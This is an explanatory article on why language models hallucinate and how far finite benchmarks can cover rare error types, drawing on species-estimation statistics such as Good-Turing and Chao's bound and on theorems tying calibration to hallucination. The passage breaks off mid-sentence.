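# The long tail of real-world hallucinations and the limits of benchmark coverage

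## Hallucinations, benchmarks and what is meant by a long tail

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write replies to requests. Some of what it writes is wrong but reads just like the rest. Researchers call these errors *hallucinations*. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Researchers mostly measure how often a model hallucinates with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. But people make an enormous variety of requests, and while a few kinds of error are common, a great many others are rare. These rare kinds form a *long tail*, a term from statistics for the many items in a distribution that are each rare but together make up a substantial share. A benchmark of a few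 hundred or a few thousand questions can cover only some of them.

### Wrong about the world, wrong about the source

More fully, a hallucination is model output stated as fact that is either false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the two parts of this definition to different research traditions. Machine translation researchers used the word first, for translations unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for statements that the original document does not support. As models grew more capable, the word came to cover any fluent falsehood, whether or not there was a document to check it against.

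Liu and colleagues give an example of each kind. In the first, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers Haruki Murakami. The winner was Jon Fosse, so this is an error against world knowledge. In the second, a user pastes in a news article and asks for a summary. The article says that a company called TechCorp reported quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected, but the model writes that TechCorp beat expectations. This is an error against a supplied source, and a reader can confirm it from the article alone.

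The same sentence can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true of the world but contradicts the passage. Whether the reply counts as a hallucination depends on whether the test's makers chose the world or the passage as the reference, so a hallucination rate means little unless they state their choice.

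*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) classifies a claim as supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to a given body of evidence. Liu and colleagues count a response as hallucinated only if at least one of its claims is false, and set undetermined claims aside as unknown. The usual rule in summarization is stricter, and counts even a true statement as a hallucination if the document does not support it. The two-part definition above follows the stricter rule wherever there is a source to follow.

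### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A curated benchmark starts with *items* that its makers have chosen and checked. For world knowledge, an item is typically a question with a *reference answer*. For faithfulness to a source, it is an instruction and a document, and the document serves as the reference. The model under test responds to each item, and a *grader*, either a person or, often, another language model, decides whether the response contains a hallucination. A formula then turns these verdicts into a score. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks, only a fraction of which deal with hallucination.

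The formula matters because a model can also decline to answer or say that it does not know, which is called *abstention*. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A hallucination benchmark that reports only accuracy would rank o4-mini slightly higher, even though it gave wrong answers far more often.

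This kind of scoring also gives developers a reason to build models that guess. In OpenAI's example, a model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while one that answers "I don't know" is certain to earn none. If the benchmark instead subtracts a point for each wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

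Error rates also depend on whether a grader judges a whole response at once or splits it into separate claims and judges each. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives both rates for the same traffic. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The error rate for o3 was therefore nearly three times as high when measured by claim and more than four times as high when measured by response.

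An o3 response contained 7.7 correct claims on average, which implies around nine claims in total. If errors fell at random, about 70% of responses would contain at least one, but the chart shows 22%. Either the errors are concentrated in a minority of responses, or many are too minor to be included in the second count, and the chart alone doesn't show which. The number of claims, which is the denominator of the error rate, also depends on how the grader splits a response. Belikova and Rykov conclude that claim-level results from different splitting rules are not directly interchangeable.

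### Four different tails

People who speak of the long tail of hallucinations may have any of four distributions in mind.

The most familiar kind of long tail ranks facts by how often they appear in a model's training text. The capital of France appears very often, while a particular computer scientist's birthday may appear once or never. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. A model cannot work out a birthday from general patterns, so if the date was not in its training text, it can only abstain or guess.

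A second distribution ranks *requests* by how often users make them. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, into occupational tasks from O*NET, a US database of what people do at work. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations on Claude.ai, down from 24% three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, so the shape of this tail can change within months. It also depends on how broad the categories are. One O*NET task covers many different requests, and the top ten would make up a smaller share if the categories were narrower.

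*Error types* also have a long tail. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of financial conversations in Korean, sorts hallucinations into five types. It let two leading models answer freely, collected 808 responses and judged 282 of them to be hallucinations. Three of the five types together accounted for only 35 of the 282. Researchers choose how to define the types, and they have drawn up many competing lists.

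The last distribution ranks errors by *harm*. A wrong birthday for a stranger does almost no harm, while a wrong drug dose can kill. Some benchmarks record a little of this: Belikova and Rykov describe one that separates minor from major inaccuracies, and another that labels hallucinations as benign or unwanted. But these labels describe the text, and harm depends on what the reader does next. A simple count of errors misleads most in this tail, since one severe error can outweigh thousands of trivial ones.

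An error can be in the tail of one of these four distributions without being in the tail of the others. The TechCorp summary is an example. Summarizing a news article is a very common request, and the facts are not rare in the relevant sense, because they are in the text the user supplied. But flatly contradicting a supplied document can be an uncommon type of error. In the *K-FinHallu* trial, it accounted for 19 of the 282 hallucinations. The harm is also considerable if the reader buys shares because of the summary. This error is therefore in the head of the request distribution and in the tails of the type and harm distributions.

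Kalai's birthday is nearly the reverse, because the fact is obscure but confidently inventing a detail is a common kind of error, and it would harm hardly anyone. A benchmark full of obscure birthdays would test the tail of facts very well but would not detect bad summaries. Models can also fail on questions that don't involve obscure facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1.

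### Prevalence and coverage

*Prevalence* is the share of answers, or of claims, in actual use that are hallucinated. Write p(x) for the share of real requests that are of kind x, and h(x) for the chance that the model hallucinates on a request of that kind. Then

prevalence = Σ p(x) · h(x),

with the sum running over every kind of request that users make. A benchmark with n items estimates something that looks similar,

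score = (1/n) · Σ h(xᵢ),

with the sum running over the items that its makers picked. The two agree if the items mirror real use, and otherwise they can be very far apart. Suppose 99% of requests are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and the remaining 1% are hard, with an error rate of 50%. Prevalence is then about 1.5%, and a test made up only of hard items will report 50%. Neither figure is mistaken.

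OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test results published with that model's release, reports factual accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged an error. OpenAI expects error rates in these conversations to be much higher than in *production traffic*, the requests that users actually send to a deployed system. Estimating how common errors are requires something close to a random sample of that traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this approach for content policy violations and estimates, for example, 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns.

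When hallucinations are rare, the grader's mistakes matter more. If 1% of answers are hallucinated, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the others, about two thirds of its flags will be false alarms.

*Coverage* is the share of what occurs in use that a test set represents. It can be measured by frequency or by type, and the two figures can be very different. Ecologists distinguish them because they face the same problem when sampling insects. In *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights*, Kortmann, Chao and colleagues (2025) describe an imaginary community of 103 species. Three species make up 50%, 30% and 15% of all individuals, and the other hundred make up 0.05% each. A collector who catches three insects, one of each common species, has covered 95% of the community by frequency but only about 3% by type.

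If error types are treated like species, a test set could represent 95% of the hallucinations that users encounter while covering only three of the 103 ways the model goes wrong, or about 3%. The 95% matters for estimating an average error rate, but the 3% matters to someone who wants assurance that no dangerous type has gone unnoticed.

Kortmann and colleagues explain that a sample can be used to estimate its own coverage by frequency accurately, and hence the *missing mass*, the probability that the next observation belongs to a type absent from the sample so far. However, a sample usually can't provide an accurate estimate of the total number of species.

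### Where the errors and the questions come from

Test builders get errors in three ways. *Natural* errors are ones a model made in ordinary use. *Elicited* errors are also made by a model, but under conditions meant to provoke them, such as withholding the document a question depends on. *Constructed* errors are ones the builders wrote into the test data so that they would know exactly where each one is. Belikova and Rykov call roughly the same categories natural, semi-natural and synthetic.

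Benchmark builders often avoid natural errors. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of constructed errors, explains that natural hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models, and are expensive to label. Constructing errors solves these problems but changes the distribution. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), a test built on long image captions, has both a natural and a constructed version. The natural version has one error about the camera and eight about the scene, while the constructed version has 92 and 86. The constructed version has plenty of camera errors for testing whether an automatic detector can spot them, but it doesn't show how often a model makes them.

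Benchmark items also come from different kinds of sources. *Open-domain* sources, such as Wikipedia, the web or general chat logs, cover many fields, while *domain-specific* sources, such as court records, clinical notes or software package registries, cover only one.

A finite test can measure how often a model hallucinates and still miss rare types of hallucination. Suppose researchers draw 2,000 responses at random from real traffic, grade them without error and find 100 hallucinations. They can then estimate the prevalence at 5%, give or take about one percentage point. But a type that accounts for one hallucination in a thousand has only about a 10% chance of appearing among those 100, so the researchers have only a sample of the types that occur. Facts, requests, error types and harms each have their own long tail, and for each we need to know whether a finite test set can measure it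 or only sample it.

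## What sampling theory says about errors not yet seen

### One rare type

Suppose a model invents a court case once in every 10,000 answers. A tester draws 1,000 answers at random from real use and checks them all. Each answer has a 0.9999 chance of being free of this error, so the chance that the tester never sees it is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, the tester needs about 30,000 answers. A service that gives a million answers a day will produce the error about 100 times a day.

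The same calculation in reverse shows how much a clean result is worth. If the error occurs at rate p, then n random answers contain none of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, if a random test of 1,000 answers turns up no cases of an error, the tester can be 95% confident that the error's true rate is below 0.3%. A service that gives a million answers a day could still make up to 3,000 such errors a day.

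The rule applies to a single error type that the tester named before looking at the answers. If a hundred error types each occurred in 0.3% of answers, a 1,000-answer test would miss about five of them on average.

### Many rare types at once

Suppose the model has 5,000 error types, each of which occurs once in 100,000 answers, so that together they affect 5% of answers. A random test of 1,000 answers will contain about 50 errors, and the 95% margin of error for the overall error rate will be 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. That is accurate enough for most purposes. But nearly all of the 50 errors will be of different types, so the tester will have seen only about 50 of the 5,000 types, or 1%.

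Larger tests improve both results, but at very different speeds.

| Random answers checked | Margin on the 5% rate | Types seen, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.4 points | about 50 |
| 10,000 | ±0.4 points | about 480 |
| 100,000 | ±0.14 points | about 3,160 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.04 points | nearly all |

With 10,000 answers, the tester knows the rate to within half a point and still hasn't seen 90% of the types.

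The margin of error on the rate depends only on the total rate and the number of answers. If just five types made up the 5%, at 1% each, the margin would still be 1.4 points, although the tester would almost certainly see all five. To estimate the rate, the tester only has to recognize that an answer is wrong, whatever the type of error, but listing the types requires seeing at least one example of each.

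The 1.4-point margin also depends on drawing the sample at random. In a random sample, each type appears on average in proportion to how often it occurs in use, even if nobody knows that frequency beforehand. When people choose the items, the proportions reflect their choices, so a test of only hard items could give a result of 50% when prevalence was about 1.5%. Adding more hard items would only narrow the margin around 50%. The rule of three also fails when items are hand-picked, because a clean result on 1,000 of them does not bound how often an error occurs in use.

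One advantage of hand-picked items is that they can target rare errors. A random test needs about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a given type of error that occurs once in 100,000 answers, while a tester who already suspects that type can write twenty requests designed to trigger it. This only works for types that somebody has thought of.

### The share still unseen

A sample can't list the types it missed, but it can show how often they will turn up. The tool for this is the *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The two had worked on such problems as wartime codebreakers. The estimate is

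missing mass ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of singletons, the types that appear exactly once.

Suppose a team collects 200 hallucinations from randomly drawn answers and sorts them into 60 types. Thirty types appear once, ten appear twice, and the other twenty account for 150 cases. The estimated missing mass, which is the probability that the next hallucination belongs to a type the team has never seen, is 30/200, or 15%. If the 200 hallucinations came from 4,000 answers, the chance that the next answer contains an unseen type is about 30/4,000, or 0.75%.

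*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2026) derives the formula by leaving out one observation at a time, which shows how counts of seen errors can measure unseen ones. If one hallucination is removed from the 200 and its type doesn't appear among the other 199, it would have been new to someone who had seen only those. This happens exactly when the type is a singleton, so 30 of the 200 removals produce something new. The derivation requires no assumption about how many types there are or how common each one is.

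Because of the removal, the estimate strictly describes a sample of 199. This makes it slightly too high on average, but by no more than 1/n, or half a point here. Chance adds a larger error. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that in large samples the expected squared error is close to

(1/n) · [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)],

where f₂ is the number of types seen twice. For the team's 200 hallucinations, this gives a typical error of 3.4 points, so the true missing mass probably lies between about 8% and 22%. Even for the least favourable distribution of types, the typical error at this sample size is only about 5.6 points.

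Guaranteed bounds on the error are much looser. Kalai and colleagues, whose theory of rare facts relies on singletons in training text, use a bound that holds for any distribution at any chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, it allows an error of 36 percentage points with 200 observations. Reducing that to half a point takes about a million observations.

With very few observations, a single case can change the estimate substantially. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model was asked fifteen times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It named Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three singletons in fifteen answers give an estimated missing mass of 20%. The true value, which the researchers chose for the illustration, was 21%. By the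 formula of Rajaraman and colleagues, the typical error here is about 17 percentage points. If a sixteenth answer had been Qatar, the estimate would have dropped to 12.5%, and if it had been a new country, the estimate would have risen to 25%. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 50% when singletons dominate. This makes the estimate steadier but adds no information beyond the fifteen answers.

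### A floor under the number of types

The missing mass doesn't show how many types are missing. The team's 15% could consist of 50 types or of 5,000. The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound that uses only the types seen once and twice:

unseen types ≥ f₁² / (2f₂).

For the 200 hallucinations, the minimum number of unseen types is 30²/(2 × 10), or 45. The team has therefore seen 60 types out of at least 105. Its sample covers about 85% of hallucinations by frequency but at most 57% of the types.

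*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) gives a short derivation. It assumes that every type appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, the ratio of types seen once to types never seen is λ, and the ratio of types seen twice to types seen once is λ/2. The team saw 30 types once and 10 types twice, so λ/2 is 10/30 and λ is 2/3. The number of unseen types is then 30 divided by 2/3, or 45.

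The result is only a lower bound because, in practice, types differ in frequency. The types that a sample misses are on average rarer than the types it catches once. The formula uses the same λ for both, so it underestimates how many unseen types it takes to account for the 30 singletons. If the unseen types averaged 0.1 appearances per 200 hallucinations, there would be 300 of them.

The floor can also be far too low because the sample is small. In the example with 5,000 types, a test of 1,000 answers will probably find about 50 errors, each of a different type. Chao's formula then divides by zero. *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used* (Deng, Umbach and Neufeld, 2024) gives a common correction, f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)). With these data it estimates 1,225 unseen types, when the true number is about 4,950. The Good-Turing estimate is much more accurate. All 50 errors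 are singletons, so it puts the missing mass at 100% of errors, and the true figure is 99%. The tester can therefore tell that almost all errors belong to types not yet seen, but learns very little about how many such types there are.

*Completing Linnaeus’s inventory of the Swedish insect fauna* compared several such estimators on insect groups that experts had already catalogued, so the true number of species was known. The estimates became reasonably robust only once a sample contained 50–60% of the species. At 50%, the worst estimates were off by a factor of about 1.9. Someone counting error types can't check whether a sample has passed the 50% mark without knowing the total they are trying to estimate. The team with 60 types has seen at most 57% of the total, and possibly far less. *Constructing a lower-bound estimate of the global number of insect species* gives only a minimum, on the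 grounds that even the best methods can't provide an accurate total when many rare species remain undetected.

### Projecting further ahead

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, treats the missing mass and the total number of types as two ends of one problem. The missing mass is the probability that the next hallucination will be of a new type, and the total is the number of types an endless series would reveal. The number of new types in the next 200 or 20,000 hallucinations is the case between these two, and it matters more for planning a test.

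The question goes back to butterflies. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping them in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, recount the story along with the answer that Good and Toulmin later derived, which alternately adds and subtracts the entries in Corbet's table:

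118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75.

The reasoning is as follows. Suppose a species turns up λ times on average in two years. The chance that Corbet misses it on his first trip and catches it on a second trip t times as long is e^(−λ) · (1 − e^(−tλ)). Expanding the second factor as a series gives terms with alternating signs, and summed over all species these terms match the expected entries in the table. The general formula is

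new types ≈ t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

The powers of t make no difference when t is 1, but when t is 2, each column of the table counts for twice as much as the one before. Applied to the fifteen columns that Orlitsky and colleagues print, the formula predicts 8,388 new species from four more years of trapping, although those columns contain only 435 species in all. Without the last column, which records six species caught fifteen times each, the prediction is minus 188,220. The number of species Corbet caught fifteen times is almost no evidence about the species he never caught, yet it now determines the prediction.

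In 1976, Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted stabilized the formula by shrinking its later terms, in a paper on how many words Shakespeare knew. They treated each distinct word as a species and each use of it as a capture, so the unseen species were words he knew but never used in his surviving works. Their method worked well in practice, but for decades nobody could prove how far ahead it could reliably predict. Orlitsky and colleagues then proved that, with suitable shrinking, the range of reliable prediction, as a multiple of the original sample, grows in proportion to the logarithm of the sample size. No method that has to work for every distribution can do better.

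*Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) gives the best achievable squared error, as a fraction of the largest possible, when projecting from a sample of size n to further data r times as large. This error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(r+1)). Cutting it tenfold takes about ten times as much data when the projection covers one further sample of the same size, and about 100,000 times as much when it covers nine.

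Predicting further ahead requires assuming a shape for the tail. Eriksson uses a power law, under which the number of types found grows as a fixed power of the sample size. A simple estimate of that power is the share of observed types that are singletons, which for the team's 60 types is 30/60, or 0.5. Another 2,000 hallucinations, ten times the original sample, would then reveal 60 × (11^0.5 − 1), or about 139 new types. But the original 200 hallucinations are also compatible with exactly 45 unseen types, Chao's minimum, in which case further testing could reveal at most 45.

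### From butterflies to software bugs

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these methods to software testing. Security researchers often use a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to another program to try to make it crash. Böhme treated each input as a captured animal and each distinct path through the tested program's code as a species.

In his main example, the fuzzer AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After twelve hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths and no crashes. It had followed 447 of these paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that this figure is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because an input that exposed one would also follow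 a new path.

Estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. Chao's formula gave about 6,370 at twelve hours and about 5,200 at twenty-four. After a week and 973 million inputs, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate was 5,408. The first estimate was much too high for a formula meant to give a minimum, probably because AFL doesn't draw inputs independently. It builds new inputs from earlier ones that produced interesting behavior. This dependence also threw off one of Böhme's forecasts of code coverage, the share of the program's statements that the inputs had run. Most of the forecasts were within a percentage point of the result, but the one made ten minutes into the run predicted 71.7% coverage at fifteen minutes, and AFL reached 83.3%.

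Böhme also cautions that the estimates apply only to inputs that AFL can generate. A path that is common for a fuzzer may be one that no user ever takes, so Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered*, propose counting bugs as users meet them during a trial release. The same formula, f₁/n, then estimates the chance that the next user meets an undiscovered bug. Similarly, language model testers who want to estimate what users will meet need to count singletons in production traffic rather than among prompts that a red team wrote to cause trouble.

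Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call their estimate a conservative upper bound, which is true only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 user reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true missing mass 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the truth in only 53% of the simulated samples, so a developer with a single sample can't rely on it as an upper bound. They also warn against applying the formula to a list that keeps one entry per bug, because every bug is then a singleton and the formula always gives 100%. The formula fails in the same way on a benchmark whose makers have removed near-duplicates.

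### What counts as a type

Every estimate above changes with the rule for sorting errors into types. Error types depend much more on the person sorting than butterfly species do, since the species exist whether or not anyone sorts them. If the team had put its 200 hallucinations into five broad types, it would have seen all five many times, and the estimated missing mass would be zero. If it had treated every hallucination as its own type, the estimate would be 100%, and both calculations would be correct.

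Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measure this effect directly. They start from the idea that seeing a situation once isn't enough for a machine learning system to handle it reliably. So they set a minimum number of examples, τ, and define *blind-spot mass* as the share of real use that falls into situations with fewer examples than that:

Bₙ(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over every situation x with fewer than τ examples in the sample,

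where P(x) is how often situation x occurs in use. With τ = 1, this is the ordinary missing mass. Accuracy then splits into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) · accuracy where examples are plentiful + B · accuracy where they are scarce.

If 20% of use falls in the blind spot, and the system is right 95% of the time outside it and 60% of the time inside it, overall accuracy is 88%. Pal and colleagues call this a ceiling on accuracy, which slightly overstates the result, because the equation holds for any division of cases into two groups. It limits accuracy only if the system performs worse where examples are scarce, and that needs separate evidence.

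Their most useful result is that the blind-spot mass rises when the same data are sorted more finely. They took 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people and sorted them by activity, such as walking, which gave 14 situations. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. Each finer division of the same recordings left fewer examples per situation, and the blind-spot mass rose.

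Pal and colleagues also report that with τ = 5 the blind-spot mass was about 95% for both motion data and a set of 275 hospital admissions, which they take as a sign of a general pattern. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They divided the motion data more finely for this comparison than in their other tests, and a coarser division would have given a lower figure. The hospital result means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that appeared fewer than five times, which isn't surprising in such a small sample.

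None of these data come from language models. The paper presents its method as a form of Good-Turing estimation, but its empirical figures use *plug-in frequencies*, which treat each situation's share of the sample as its share of real use. A situation missing from the sample therefore gets a weight of zero. With τ = 1, the plug-in figure is always zero, however much of real use the sample misses, whereas the Good-Turing estimate would count the singletons, the situations seen exactly once.

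Researchers have not yet measured how the number of distinct failure patterns in language models grows as they examine more failures within one application. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) reports that a small number of recurring patterns covers most failures, but adds that its counts do not show this growth. Plotting it, with a fixed rule for sorting failures into patterns, would show whether new patterns are running out or still appearing at a steady rate.

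### Clustered errors, changing traffic and faulty grading

The formulas also assume that observations are independent draws, but hallucinations within the same conversation often aren't. If a user asks for ten references and the model invents all ten in the same way, the team records one type ten times. That type is then not counted as a singleton, even though it appeared in only one conversation, so the estimated missing mass is too low. Eriksson makes the same point about butterflies, which gather in groups, and suggests treating days rather than individual butterflies as the independent units. For a chatbot, the natural unit is the conversation, or perhaps the user.

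In some cases, no choice of unit makes prediction possible. Eriksson imagines an island whose animals all live in one cave, so that an expedition finds either every species or none. An expedition that misses the cave has no basis for a prediction. A fault in a model's search tool could similarly produce dozens of new error types in one afternoon.

A second assumption is that the future will resemble the sample. Requests change, as the mix of tasks on Claude.ai did within three months. Developers also replace models, and a new model may stop making some types of error and start making others. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe their estimate as a snapshot of the software in its current state, and make no claim about how one estimate relates to the next. If a developer updates a model every few weeks, the errors collected over a year come from several different distributions.

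The rule of three assumes that the grader catches every error. If the grader catches only 60% of them, a test of n answers in which it finds no errors supports an upper limit on the error rate of 5/n instead of 3/n.

The estimates that rely on singletons are more sensitive to grading mistakes, because a grader is most likely to miss or wrongly report an error type that appears only once. If the team's grader overlooked half of the 30 singletons, the estimated missing mass would fall from 15% to 8%, and Chao's minimum would fall from 45 unseen types to 11. If the grader instead flagged ten correct answers as errors, each for a different reason, the estimated missing mass would rise to 19% and the minimum to 80. Modest grading mistakes change Chao's minimum this much because its formula squares the number of singletons.

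Microbiologists already have this problem. They identify bacteria from fragments of DNA, and a fragment that appears only once, called a singleton, may come from a rare species or from a machine's reading error. Widely used software deletes singletons by default. Deng and colleagues found that many researchers then apply Chao's formula to the remaining data, which lacks the real singletons the formula needs, and they call the results meaningless. Keeping the singletons is also unreliable, because a large share of them are reading errors. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* proposes replacing the observed number of singletons with an estimate when the observed number is in doubt.

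Evaluators of a language model could use that correction, or have experts recheck every hallucination type that appeared only once, which for the team would mean rereading 30 answers. Rechecking would remove false alarms, but it would not find errors that the grader passed as correct. If the grader can't recognize a type of error, that type adds nothing to f₁, f₂ or n, and the estimates are the same however common it is.

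## Rare facts: proofs and controlled tests

A language model's training begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Each appearance of a fact adjusts the model slightly towards reproducing it. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that when a fact is rare, such as a little-known person's birthday, adjustments from later text often overwrite what little the model learned of it. But sentences that give someone's birthday are very common, so the model learns to write them fluently about anyone, including people whose birthdays it never stored.

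### A minimum rate for calibrated models

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this idea into a theorem about *arbitrary facts*. These are facts that can't be inferred from any rule, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn how numbers work. Kalai and Vempala prove that a well-calibrated pretrained model must hallucinate on arbitrary facts at about the *singleton rate*, the share of factual statements in the training text that appear there exactly once.

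A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to language models by grouping all plausible statements according to the probability the model gives them. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of its output as it does of real text. This is a weak requirement, because even a useless model that picked at random among all plausible statements would meet it.

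Suppose the training text contains 100 million sentences that give someone's birthday, and 20 million of them are about people who appear in only one such sentence. The singleton rate is the share of sentences about these people, which is 20%, though they could make up far more than 20% of the people mentioned. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of further birthday sentences from the same sources would be about people whose birthdays don't appear in the training text.

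A calibrated model has to reserve some probability for those sentences, but it can't tell which are true. Each unseen person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing in the training text favors any of them. Whichever group the right dates fall into, wrong dates outnumber them by hundreds to one and share the group's probability. About 20% of the model's birthday sentences will therefore be false.

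The full result holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of training documents, and e^s is the minimum number of plausible falsehoods per true statement. The last term is small for any large corpus. The term before it is small only if falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, as they do for statements about lunch, which could combine any of a thousand dishes with any of a thousand places. A birthday has only 364 false alternatives, so at 99% confidence the term is at least 82 percentage points and the bound gives no information about the birthday example. The informal argument still works, but only a later theorem made it precise.

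Kalai and Vempala also assume that every training document is true, contains at most one fact and comes independently from an unchanging source, and that the model writes without a prompt. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, so they strengthen the conclusion. *Regularity* is the assumption whose failure could help the model. It means that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common. This fails if, for example, someone eats the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit and guess correctly. A looser version of the theorem allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others, but has a larger error term.

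The theorem also implies that some hallucinations are avoidable, statistically speaking. Published papers appear in many reference lists, CVs and indexes, so few should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references are not statistically inevitable, and suggest limited model capacity as one other cause.

### Writing an answer and judging one

Kalai and colleagues later derived the result from a simpler task, deciding whether a given answer is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements, then

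error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − V/E − miscalibration.

The judge can make two kinds of mistakes. If it accepts a tenth of all possible errors, each of them has a probability above 1/E, so the model must produce errors at least a tenth of the time. If it rejects truths that make up a tenth of real text, calibration requires about a tenth of the model's output to be rejected statements. At most V/E of the output can be rejected truths, so the rest of that tenth must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up only half of the test.

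This version needs calibration only at the acceptance threshold. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce this calibration. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up together would improve its predictions, and training would normally have made such a simple change already.

The new theorem also covers prompts and abstention. The training text may include "I don't know" as the answer to some questions, and those answers don't count as singletons. For the 100 million birthday sentences, the error terms come to about two percentage points, so a model must err on at least 18% of birthday questions, less any miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that errs on at most about 20.1%, so a calibrated model can come close to the minimum. If "I don't know" had replaced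 the birthday for half of the 20 million people who appear once, the singleton rate would have been 10% instead of 20%. But people seldom publish sentences about birthdays they don't know, and a calibrated model abstains only about as often as abstentions appear in its training text.

Further training could teach a model to abstain more. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring rules work against this by rewarding guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, with one point for a right answer, none for an abstention and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability q then expects to gain from answering only if

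q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to q > t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. At 75% it costs three, although the paper prints two. The proposal is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which new scoring reduced hallucination.

### Dropping an assumption

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, a developer might hope to avoid the problem by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this isn't enough. They define *innovation* as the share of a model's output that does not appear in its training text. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of plausible statements absent from the training text. With probability at least 1 − δ,

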